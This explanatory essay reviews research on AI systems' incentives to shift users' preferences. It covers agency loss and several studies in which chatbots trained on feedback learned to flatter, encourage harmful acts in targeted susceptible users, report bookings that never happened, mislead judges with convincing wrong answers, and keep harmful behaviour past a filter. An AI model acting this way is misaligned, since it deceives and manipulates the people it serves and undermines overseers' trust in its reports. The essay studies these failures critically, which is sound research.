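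The paper proves that such incentives are unavoidable in one simple case. Suppose the system can change a person in only one way, permanently, and the changed person would give higher scores, on long-run average, than the system could ever get by leaving the person alone. Then maximising the sum of the scores the person gives at each moment creates an influence incentive if the system plans far enough ahead. The nurse's case has this form if her change of mind is permanent, since a gain of five points per visit eventually outweighs any one-time loss of points.

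Making the system plan over a shorter period rules out slow schemes, but it can also create an incentive that a longer period would remove. Clickbait raises today's clicks and then makes users distrust the recommendations. A system that counts only today's clicks will recommend it, while one that counts the next year's clicks may learn to avoid it. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

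### Which Bob should judge?

The paper's main example is a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He becomes a believer if it shows them and goes back to normal if it stops. In his normal state he scores every exposure −100, including any that would happen while he was a believer, but as a believer he scores each one +100.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at three steps in a row:

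- **Judged by his initial preferences**, the result is −100 three times, or −300. The best policy is to leave him alone.
- **Judged by his current preferences at each step**, the result is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. That is more than the system would earn by leaving him alone, so the best policy is to convert him.
- **Judged by his final preferences**, the result is +300. Converting him would pay even if there were only one step, since the only Bob whose opinion counts is the one the system has produced.

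Existing training methods roughly correspond to these standards under simplifying assumptions. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time uses current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. People judge each answer after reading it, so this method resembles the final standard and can reward an answer for winning them over by flattery or by hiding information.

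A developer could instead learn a user's preferences once and then train the system to satisfy them, which is close to the initial standard. This gives the right result for Bob if he starts out normal. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him one. If he lost interest on his own, the system would score better by winning him back. The paper calls this lock-in. Its other example is a therapy chatbot that would keep encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them at first.

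Even judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps him writing because every further year of poetry is a success by his original standard.

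One possible defense of the current standard is that the numbers for Bob are wrong. If he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have given the first exposure −1,000, and then converting him wouldn't produce a higher total score over three steps. The paper replies that the believer could raise his scores in response, and that the two Bobs could keep answering each other with more extreme scores forever. The current standard also assumes that it makes sense to add one Bob's score to the other's. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption, just as they dispute whether anyone can compare one person's happiness with another's.

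### Eight standards and their problems

The paper compares eight standards, including two of its own, and none works in every example. Each either permits influence that many people would object to or requires so much caution that the system may do nothing useful.

| Standard | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The person's preferences at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
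| Final | Those at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those at the start | Can lock people in, or lead them into lives they dislike |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and still makes the reluctant poet write |
| Constrained current | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Permits only inaction in most of the examples |
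| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects as correct | Someone has to know which set is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | All that the person could come to have | Permits only inaction if they disagree too much |

The last standard, one of the paper's own proposals, allows the system to influence someone only if every version of the person that could result would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. This would permit some teaching, if neither the ignorant student nor the educated one objected. But it rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, because the normal Bob objects, and it rules out much helpful encouragement for the same reason.

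The paper illustrates the difficulty with Diana, who is lying tired on her sofa, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has exercised she is glad and wants it to nudge her again. Most people have more sympathy with this trainer than with Bob's recommender. Yet the two examples are mathematically identical, with the same possible states, actions and rewards. If the right answer is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no rule based only on states, actions and rewards can give it.

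A fuller description of Diana and Bob might tell the cases apart, for example by including how each feels about being changed or whether the system works by giving reasons. According to the paper, this is possible in principle, but designers will probably rarely manage to collect and encode everything relevant for a system as general as a social media feed. That seems plausible, since philosophers haven't agreed on which facts are relevant.

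The examples are tiny, and the model assumes that designers already know how each version of a person would judge every outcome. Designers would have to learn this from ratings and behaviour, which also reflect tiredness, temptation and mistakes. The examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The paper's outlook is still "cautiously optimistic". It notes that people often help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences should count.

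### Simulations of shrinking choice

Mitelut and colleagues go beyond the claim that AI systems can gain by influencing people. They argue that systems aligned only to human intent will converge on agency loss, a lasting fall in the worthwhile goals that a person can choose and achieve. They support this partly with simulations in which an artificial agent stands in for the person and repeatedly chooses among four options.

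*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, the 2023 summary of the argument, describes options that succeed at different rates but yield the same reward in the long run, so it makes no difference which ones the agent chooses. For example, options that succeed 100, 25, 10 and 1 percent of the time, with rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 for each success, would all average 1 per attempt.

A system that had to learn the value of such options from a limited number of results could still favour some of them in its suggestions, even though the person had no reason to prefer any. With these numbers, the option that succeeds least often would have about a 60 percent chance of producing no successes in 50 attempts, so the system would usually underrate it and occasionally overrate it greatly.

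In the summary's simulation, the AI system knows exactly how much the person values each option, but it also affects those values. The values drift at random, as a person's circumstances and tastes might. At each step, the system suggests the option that is currently best and raises its value by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. After 10,000 steps, one option provides all the reward. The simulated person also receives more total reward than they would without the AI system, so the system has done well by the usual measure of success.

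Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes upwards, whereas random changes partly cancel out. If the typical random change in one step is $\sigma$, and the changes are independent, then after $T$ steps they will typically have moved a value by about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. A constant push of $\sigma/200$ moves it by $\sigma T/200$. The ratio of the push to the drift is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma T/200}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{200}.$$

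After 100 steps, the push is only a twentieth of the typical drift. The two are equal after 40,000 steps, and after that the push is larger. Given enough steps, any steady influence, however weak, will outweigh independent random changes.

But 10,000 steps is not long enough for that. By then the push has moved a value only half as far as chance typically has, so something else must help to produce a single winner. Feedback probably contributes, since the system pushes whichever option is ahead and so extends a lead that began by luck. Random drift probably contributes too. If four values wander independently for 10,000 steps without limits, the highest will on average be about $73\sigma$ above the next, even with no AI system. The push can add at most $50\sigma$ to one option. The summary compares the total reward with and without the AI system, but it doesn't report how often one option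 would have taken over without it, which is needed to measure how much choice the system took away.

The result also assumes that nothing pulls the values back, but people get bored, talk to friends and return to old habits. Suppose that at each step 1 percent of any displacement disappears. A constant push of $\sigma/200$ then moves a value by no more than $\sigma/2$, however long it continues, because at that distance the pull back cancels the push. Random changes would typically move the value about $7\sigma$ either way, so the effect of the push would be hard to notice. Only studies of people can settle whether real influence accumulates or fades.

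In another version of the simulation, the AI system's knowledge of the person's values is fixed at the start, as some researchers have proposed for recommenders that polarise their users. The results are similar, because the system still pushes steadily in one direction, towards the person's original favourite, much as a system that serves Bob's initial preferences can keep him a believer.

The summary stresses that its simulated AI system has no hidden aims, which makes the simulation a useful warning that a system could reduce someone's choices without any hostile motive. But the simulation contains no influence incentive, because the programmers built in the nudging. The system doesn't discover that nudging helps it, as the nurse's assistant might. The simulation shows that agency loss is possible if a system nudges steadily and nothing counteracts it, but it doesn't show that intent-aligned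 systems must cause that loss.

### Does aligning AI to intent have to reduce agency?

The summary also gives a general argument for its claim that agency loss is guaranteed. People have many goals, and some are easier to satisfy than others. A system that tries to satisfy them all will keep giving up some of the harder ones for easier ones. As the harder goals lose importance, the options that served them disappear, until people have little left to choose between.

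The argument identifies a real pressure to change what users want, but that pressure won't necessarily narrow their wants. Suppose the nurse will consider only clinics, and there are no clinic jobs. The assistant would then get higher marks by interesting her in hospitals, schools and research posts, so it would have an incentive to widen her goals. An influence incentive is an incentive to make users easier to please. People with few and predictable wants may often be the easiest to please, but that has to be established case by case.

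The system's incentive also depends on which of the person's intentions it serves. Christiano's definition of intent alignment requires a system to try to do what the person wants, which it could do without trying to raise her later approval. If it serves what she wanted when she asked, it has no direct reason to make her easier to please, although it could still lock her into that earlier wish or lead her into a life she dislikes. The nurse's assistant has a direct incentive to make her easier to please only because its training counts a mark she gives after it has influenced her.

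An earlier post on the same idea, *Agency engineering* (2022), relies less on incentives. It argues that even aligned systems will change human intent "as a feature—not as a failure mode", because they will change the societies in which people form their intentions. For example, if people asked a very capable system to cure cancer, it might also change which experiments and how much medical surveillance they would accept. They would then have trouble telling whether they approved of its solution because it was good or because their standards had changed.

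Some AI researchers answered that a truly aligned system wouldn't try to change what people intend. A commenter on the post similarly distinguished between truly aligned systems, which would protect people from such influence, and almost aligned ones that people mistake for safe. The post's author replied that this distinction doesn't solve the problem, because culture and society help create human intentions, and nobody understands this process well enough to say what protecting it would involve. This is a good reason to doubt that any powerful system could leave people's intentions unchanged, but the changes wouldn't necessarily leave people with less control. Printing and public schooling also changed what people wanted, and gave many people more goals to choose from.

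A reader of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* gave a different reply, saying that protecting agency is already part of what people intend and calling the preference for agency a "paradigmatic human value". The author wanted agency to have separate priority so that a system couldn't gradually trade it away.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the nurse values keeping a specialist career open at 2 points, and the assistant can gain her 3 points of convenience by steering her into a job that closes it off. An assistant that maximises the total will steer her into that job. If the option is really worth 2 points to her, the reader is right and she has lost nothing she would have wanted to keep. But if she valued it at 5 points before months of conversations with the assistant, then the assistant first lowered the value she placed on the option and then steered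 her into giving it up. Learning her values more accurately wouldn't prevent this, because by then 2 points would be the accurate figure.

The proposed answer depends on how far an assistant can lower the value people place on their own options. Showing that human values are flexible isn't enough, because values that an assistant lowers may recover when the person talks to someone else.

Mitelut and colleagues would guard against the danger by scoring the effect on a person's agency separately from their satisfaction, so that the system can't trade one for the other. Someone then has to decide which options deserve protection. The summary proposes leaving that evaluation to highly capable AI systems rather than to people, because such systems could influence people's judgement of whether they had been harmed. People would therefore have to trust an AI system's assessment of their interests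 even when they disagree with it.

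## Can AI systems learn to steer people without being told how?

An influence incentive has no effect unless training leads a system to act on it. To test whether training does this, researchers reward a system for a result, such as a person making a particular choice or giving a thumbs-up, without telling it how to get that result. If a prompt told the system to flatter people, the test couldn't show whether it would have learned to do so from the reward alone.

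### Practising on a model of human choice

The clearest early demonstration used simple computer games and no language. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an AI system, which they called an adversary, to push players towards choices the researchers had picked. Training it directly on people would have taken too many games, so they first recorded people playing normally and fitted a small neural network to predict each player's next move. The adversary then practised against this network by reinforcement learning, earning a reward whenever the simulated player made the desired choice. Finally, the researchers tested it on new people.

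In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if they won. The adversary set in advance which squares would win each time, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so neither was better overall. The network had learned from 484 people. When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70 percent of the time.

The adversary did this by assigning wins to the other square mainly when the player was about to choose the target, so the player never saw them. If a player moved away from the target, it briefly made the target win more often. Nobody programmed these tactics, and they depended on how people play. When tested against the model of human players, an adversary trained on that model drew 76 percent of choices to the target, while one trained on a standard learning algorithm drew only 58 percent.

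The second game asked players to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the third game, players could invest money with the adversary, which received triple the amount and decided how much to repay. One version, rewarded for its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A version rewarded for equal earnings left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings. The researchers tested these versions on 209 and 155 people.

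These results come from real people, but the researchers chose the adversary's goal, and it worked out only how to steer players toward it. The adversary also controlled almost everything players could learn about the game. An assistant advising the nurse has much less control over what she learns, since she can phone the clinic.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Chatbot developers usually want satisfied users and don't ask for steering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether steering could appear anyway. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. They then repeatedly retrained Llama to give more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

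Harmful tactics appeared within a few rounds of retraining, in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to report bookings that hadn't happened, or to talk users out of the trip.
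- **Advice.** Users were unsure about a harmful step, such as trying smoking. Those who took it enjoyed it and rated the later conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

The advice setting is closest to the nurse's two conversations, because the chatbot gains by changing what someone does before the later rating. However, Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot mostly learned to tell people what they already wanted to hear.

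Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot in the therapy setting learned harmful encouragement even when they made only 2 percent of users approve of it. The chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Encouraging drug use in every conversation would have lost far more approval than it gained, but each conversation came with some background about the user, which was enough to tell the two groups apart. The chatbot still singled out the susceptible users when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

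The researchers tried two defences. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on general tests of flattery and toxicity. Such tests can miss targeted behaviour because they don't include the user details that trigger it.

They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in several settings, but training still favoured harmful answers that users liked and the filter missed. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter detected most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot could still learn to give them from borderline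 examples that got through.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers' instructions determined what they would approve of. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, but it does show that training can teach a chatbot to identify such people even when they are uncommon.

### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the reward came from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. After training, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

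Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For programs, acceptance rose from 30 to 48 percent. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the judges relied on a few of their own test cases, which the programs often passed.

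In the programming experiment, the model scored a point if its program passed the two easiest tests available, and no person's approval entered the reward. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people checking programs also tend to write a few easy tests, so a program that passed was likely to get past a person too. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was largely responsible.

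The judges were trying to find the truth and had a financial reason to. But the study measured only whether they believed an answer, not whether the answer changed what they wanted.

### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on signals from actual users. Users can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested new versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. This is close to the method Dezfouli and colleagues had used, but here the target choice is giving a heart.

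A version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more of them, and a version with three times that weight received 28 percent more, or about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the first version and 16 percent in the second.

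Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned this pattern. In the heavily weighted version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who hadn't finished. This way of winning approval is clumsy and easy to spot. A heart can also just mean that someone liked a friendlier reply, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

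In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

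Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days. Users' approval was a poor safeguard because the model's fault was being too agreeable. The case is weaker evidence of what caused the fault, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

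### From simulated people to real ones

Developers can train AI systems much more cheaply on simulated people than on real ones, so it matters whether the tactics they learn also work on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. In the sales task, the simulated audience chose one trained model's pitches over those of the original model about 56 percent of the time. Real people who compared the two also chose the trained model's pitches 56 percent of the time (520 of 925 cases).

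Deception often rose too, but by less than some headline figures suggest. For the model that El and Zou tested on people, the share of pitches misrepresenting the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, too little to explain most of the improvement in sales. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for one model and fell for the other. Training a model for an audience can therefore encourage lying, but the model can also become more persuasive in other ways.

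| Study | What the system trained on | Whom it was tested on | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | A model fitted to real players | Real players | Choices and errors in games |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users | Harmful advice, lies and users' actions |
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted human judgements, or two easy tests | Real judges | Acceptance of wrong answers |
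| Han and colleagues | A model fitted to real users' hearts | Real users | Hearts |
| El and Zou | A simulated audience | Real people, for sales only | Preferred sales pitch |

None of these experiments shows the whole process with real people, in which a chatbot trained on their approval learns to change what they want and targets those who are easiest to influence. Williams and colleagues note that such an experiment would be costly and could be unethical. The evidence that AI systems learn to target susceptible users therefore comes from simulations, while the evidence that learned tactics can affect people is much stronger.

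### Does the reward cause sycophancy?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when they need something else, such as a correction. A common explanation is that people prefer agreeable answers, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which a bias in how people compare answers carries over into the reward, and training then amplifies it.

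In a simple case, every agreeable answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than every candid one. If $k$ measures how strongly training favours reward, then

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = e^{k\Delta} \times \text{odds before}.$$

Suppose $e^{k\Delta}$ is 4. A model that agreed half the time will then agree 80 percent of the time, but one that agreed 1 percent of the time will reach only about 4 percent. The result depends on both the bias in the reward and the model's earlier behavior, and research in 2026 has complicated the usual account of each.

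Human preference data seems to have a fairly small bias toward agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. In one, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But there were exceptions, such as a gap of 23.4 points when users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, made moral claims that didn't hold up.

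Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of agreement other than human ratings. Some developers use a language model as the judge during training and give it written criteria. Criteria that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with criteria that played them down. The team tested this on one small model, using values they had selected because they seemed likely to have this effect. Putting a user's profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no further training.

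*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open models. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers, and then usually trains on preferences. Before the preference stage, each model already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

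This is strong evidence that preference training didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these models. Human approval could still have contributed indirectly, though. Developers often take their example answers from existing models, which may have been trained on people's ratings, so a new model can copy sycophancy that the earlier training produced.

Part of the disagreement also comes from treating different behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 versions of open models. Pretrained models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when someone objected without giving a reason. Models that had gone through later training stages changed their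 answers more often after such objections. Models thus seem to learn to defer to claims during pretraining and to back down when challenged during later training.

A behaviour that begins early can become much more common later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning sometimes greatly changed how often a behaviour occurred. The model's developers predicted these changes best by combining how often the behaviour occurred beforehand with how much extra reward it earned, much as the formula above would suggest. A chatbot's flattery therefore isn't enough to show that a reward taught it to flatter. To show that, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training, as Williams and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did.

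### Does steering require an intention?

The adversary that reordered shapes led people to make more mistakes, even though it received no information about its player during the game. Under Hal Ashton's proposal, it didn't intend those mistakes, because a system can intend a result only if, among other things, it can observe that result. Similarly, the programs in Wen and colleagues' study misled people after training on a reward that didn't involve people. A system can therefore learn to steer people without intending to, because selection for what works can be enough.

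Some systems produce text that looks like evidence of an intent to manipulate. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. But a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. The researchers compare this written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, who can find arguments for whatever they were already inclined to do.

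A better test is to change what a system believes and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They distinguish earning reward, which a system can do out of habit, from reward-seeking, which is acting on beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores the system's work. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader valued finishing the task, and the other implied that it valued honesty. They then gave the copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

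The copies broke the promise 40 and 24 percent of the time with a version from early in training, and 87 and 9 percent of the time with a later version. The later model's beliefs about the grader made a much larger difference, so its behaviour was closer to pursuing a goal than to repeating a habit. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simplified mathematical model of training, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes such goal-directed behaviour more likely. A plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards is useful in many tasks, whereas a particular habit may help in only a few.

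The promise was to a supervisor in a coding task, so the result doesn't show that o3 planned to manipulate users. A similar experiment could test for such planning by leading one copy of a chatbot to believe that its users respond to flattery, and another copy to believe that they respond to guilt. If each copy favoured the tactic it believed would work, habit alone would be a poor explanation for the difference.

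## How can a person's intention be measured?

To tell whether an assistant has changed the nurse's intention, a researcher needs a record of what she intended before and after talking to it. Nobody can observe an intention directly. A researcher can ask her about it, watch what she chooses or record her brain activity, but none of these methods measures exactly the commitment that Bratman described.

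### Asking people what they intend

The simplest tool is a questionnaire. A researcher might ask the nurse how strongly she agrees, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I intend to apply to the hospital this month", then average her answers to this and a few similar statements. The wording has to name an action and a time period, because someone who intends to apply someday may not intend to apply this month.

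Many of these scales come from the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model in which intention is the immediate predictor of what a person does. As *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* explains, the theory predicts intention from three factors. Attitude is how favourably the person sees the action, subjective norms are the social pressure she perceives, and perceived behavioural control is how easy or difficult she expects the action to be.

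Measuring all three could help show how an assistant changed an intention. If it told the nurse about the hospital's training, her attitude should improve. If it told her that most nurses with her record choose hospitals, the social pressure she perceives should rise. If it only pressed her to decide tonight, her intention might change while the other ratings stayed the same.

An intention scale doesn't reliably distinguish a commitment from a strong wish. A nurse who would love the hospital job but hasn't decided could easily answer 6. Asking about plans helps, since people who have committed usually start working out the details. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025), a meta-analysis of research on exercise, combined results from 27 samples and found a correlation of 0.48 between intending to exercise and having an action plan, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect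 one. People with stronger intentions tend to have more developed plans, but many report one without much of the other.

### Working out what people want from what they choose

In a stated-preference study, researchers ask the nurse to rank jobs or to say how much pay she would give up for free evenings. The study can include jobs that don't exist, but she doesn't lose any pay by saying she would give it up. To give her a reason to take every choice seriously, researchers can have her choose repeatedly between money and time off, then carry out one of her choices at random. But they can only offer small sums and free afternoons, so they can't use this method to test her choice of career.

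AI developers often have only a record of behaviour, and one way to use it is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. A common one for a choice between two jobs is

$$P(\text{clinic}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the nurse values the clinic than the hospital, and $\beta$ is how reliably her choices follow her values. If $\beta$ is zero she might as well toss a coin, and if it is very large she always takes the job she prefers.

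Suppose a woman chooses a job at a clinic over one at a hospital. The clinic job leaves her evenings free and is near her parents, while the hospital job offers extra pay that is worth 3 points to her. She might value free evenings at 5 points and living near her parents at 0, or the reverse. Either way she prefers the clinic by 2 points, so her choice can't show whether she intends to protect her evenings or to look after her parents. An assistant that guessed she wanted free evenings might later recommend a daytime job at the other end of the country. Offering her that job is also a good way to find out which she intends, because the two explanations predict different answers.

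Observing more of her choices narrows the possible explanations but doesn't leave only one. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta$, so a strong preference that she follows carelessly ($\Delta = 4$, $\beta = 0.5$) gives the same result as a weak one that she follows carefully ($\Delta = 1$, $\beta = 2$). In both cases she takes the clinic 88 percent of the time. Reversing the signs of both numbers also changes nothing, so someone who reliably picked what she disliked would look just like someone who picked what she liked. That is implausible for the nurse, but her choices alone don't rule it out. For a problem gambler, or someone still scrolling at two in the morning, it is a serious question whether the behaviour reflects what the person wants.

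Her choice may also have little to do with how she values the jobs. She may have misread the salary, missed the hospital's deadline or never heard about a third offer.

| Method | What it records | What it assumes | How it could mislead a study of AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention scale | Agreement with statements such as "I intend to apply" | People know their intentions and report them honestly | People may repeat the assistant's wording without committing to anything |
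| Stated preferences | Answers about imagined options | People would choose the same way if it counted | Answers may change when behaviour doesn't |
| Choices with real stakes | What people take when they will get it | Small choices resemble important ones | Effects on major decisions may not show up |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Behaviour over time | The model of how people choose is right | The system's own influence may look like the person's taste |

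### The gap between intention and action

People often fail to do what they intend. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* cites psychologist Paschal Sheeran's review of 422 studies, which found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour. This means that differences in intention account for about 28 percent of the variation in what people did (0.53 squared). For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* gives a correlation of 0.41 across 109 samples and 47,548 people, which accounts for about 17 percent. The gap also affects conversation. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* gives the example of people who intend to be more careful about revealing personal information when they talk to others.

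Even these modest correlations may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Someone who runs every morning will say she intends to run tomorrow and then run, but habit may explain both the intention and the run. The better test is to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too.

Thomas Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments of this kind in 2006. They expressed each effect as the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average effect was 0.66 on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups scored higher than about 75 percent of the comparison groups on intention and about 64 percent on behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* describes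 the effect on intentions as medium to large and the effect on behaviour as small to medium. It also reports, citing Sheeran, that about 47 percent of people who intend to act don't.

Strengthening people's intentions doesn't always change their behaviour. *#LetsUnlitterUK* tested ways of encouraging people to post messages against littering. One of them raised people's intentions to post, but none seemed to affect how much they posted.

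Psychologists disagree about how much the gap between intention and behaviour matters. In 2025, Dablander and colleagues criticised research on motivating climate action, arguing that such studies must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, agreed that changing behaviour is a key goal but denied that it is the only valid one. Both points have some force for research on AI influence. If a chatbot makes people intend something they never do, it has still changed them. But a company or regulator shouldn't treat a change in intentions as proof that the chatbot changes what people do, since the effect on behaviour is typically about half as large.

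### Measuring both, with a control group

Suppose a researcher recruits 200 nurses and lets chance decide which half talks to an assistant that recommends hospital work. The other half uses an assistant that only helps with formatting CVs. Everyone rates her intention to apply to a hospital before and after the conversation, and three months later the researcher checks who applied. The effect on intention is

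$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{assistant}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}.$$

If the average rises from 3.8 to 4.9 with the first assistant and from 3.9 to 4.4 in the control group, the assistant's effect is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 points. The control group's rise might come from a recruitment campaign, or from a questionnaire that got nurses thinking about hospitals. Without a control group, a researcher would have attributed all 1.1 points to the assistant.

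Now suppose 31 of the nurses who used the first assistant apply, compared with 27 in the control group. With groups this small, a gap of 4 applications could easily be due to chance. The researcher would have good evidence that the assistant changed the nurses' intentions, but little evidence that it affected whether they applied.

An assistant could also raise the number of applications without changing how strongly anyone intends to apply, for example by filling in the form and leaving the nurse one click from sending it. A questionnaire about intentions would not detect this effect, and that limitation matters more as AI systems do more of their users' tasks. But a count of applications would leave out a nurse who firmly intended to apply to a hospital that had no vacancies.

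From the ratings given before the conversation, the researcher can tell whether the assistant swayed undecided nurses or reversed settled plans. But a nurse who has just written down an intention may feel bound to stick to it. The researcher can check for this by skipping the first questionnaire for a random half of each group.

### Explaining a choice one never made

All of this assumes that people can report what they want. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this by showing people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asking which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

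According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87 percent of the switches at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after people had a chance to mention them at the end. Many people explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down, and some pointed to features that only that face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of switched and genuine choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were.

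Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. It suggests that people asked to explain a choice sometimes construct a plausible reason rather than recall what moved them. The switch may also affect later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which people came to like the rejected option more after the experimenter presented it as their choice. An assistant could conceivably have the same effect by telling the nurse "as you said, you'd prefer the hospital" when she had said no such thing.

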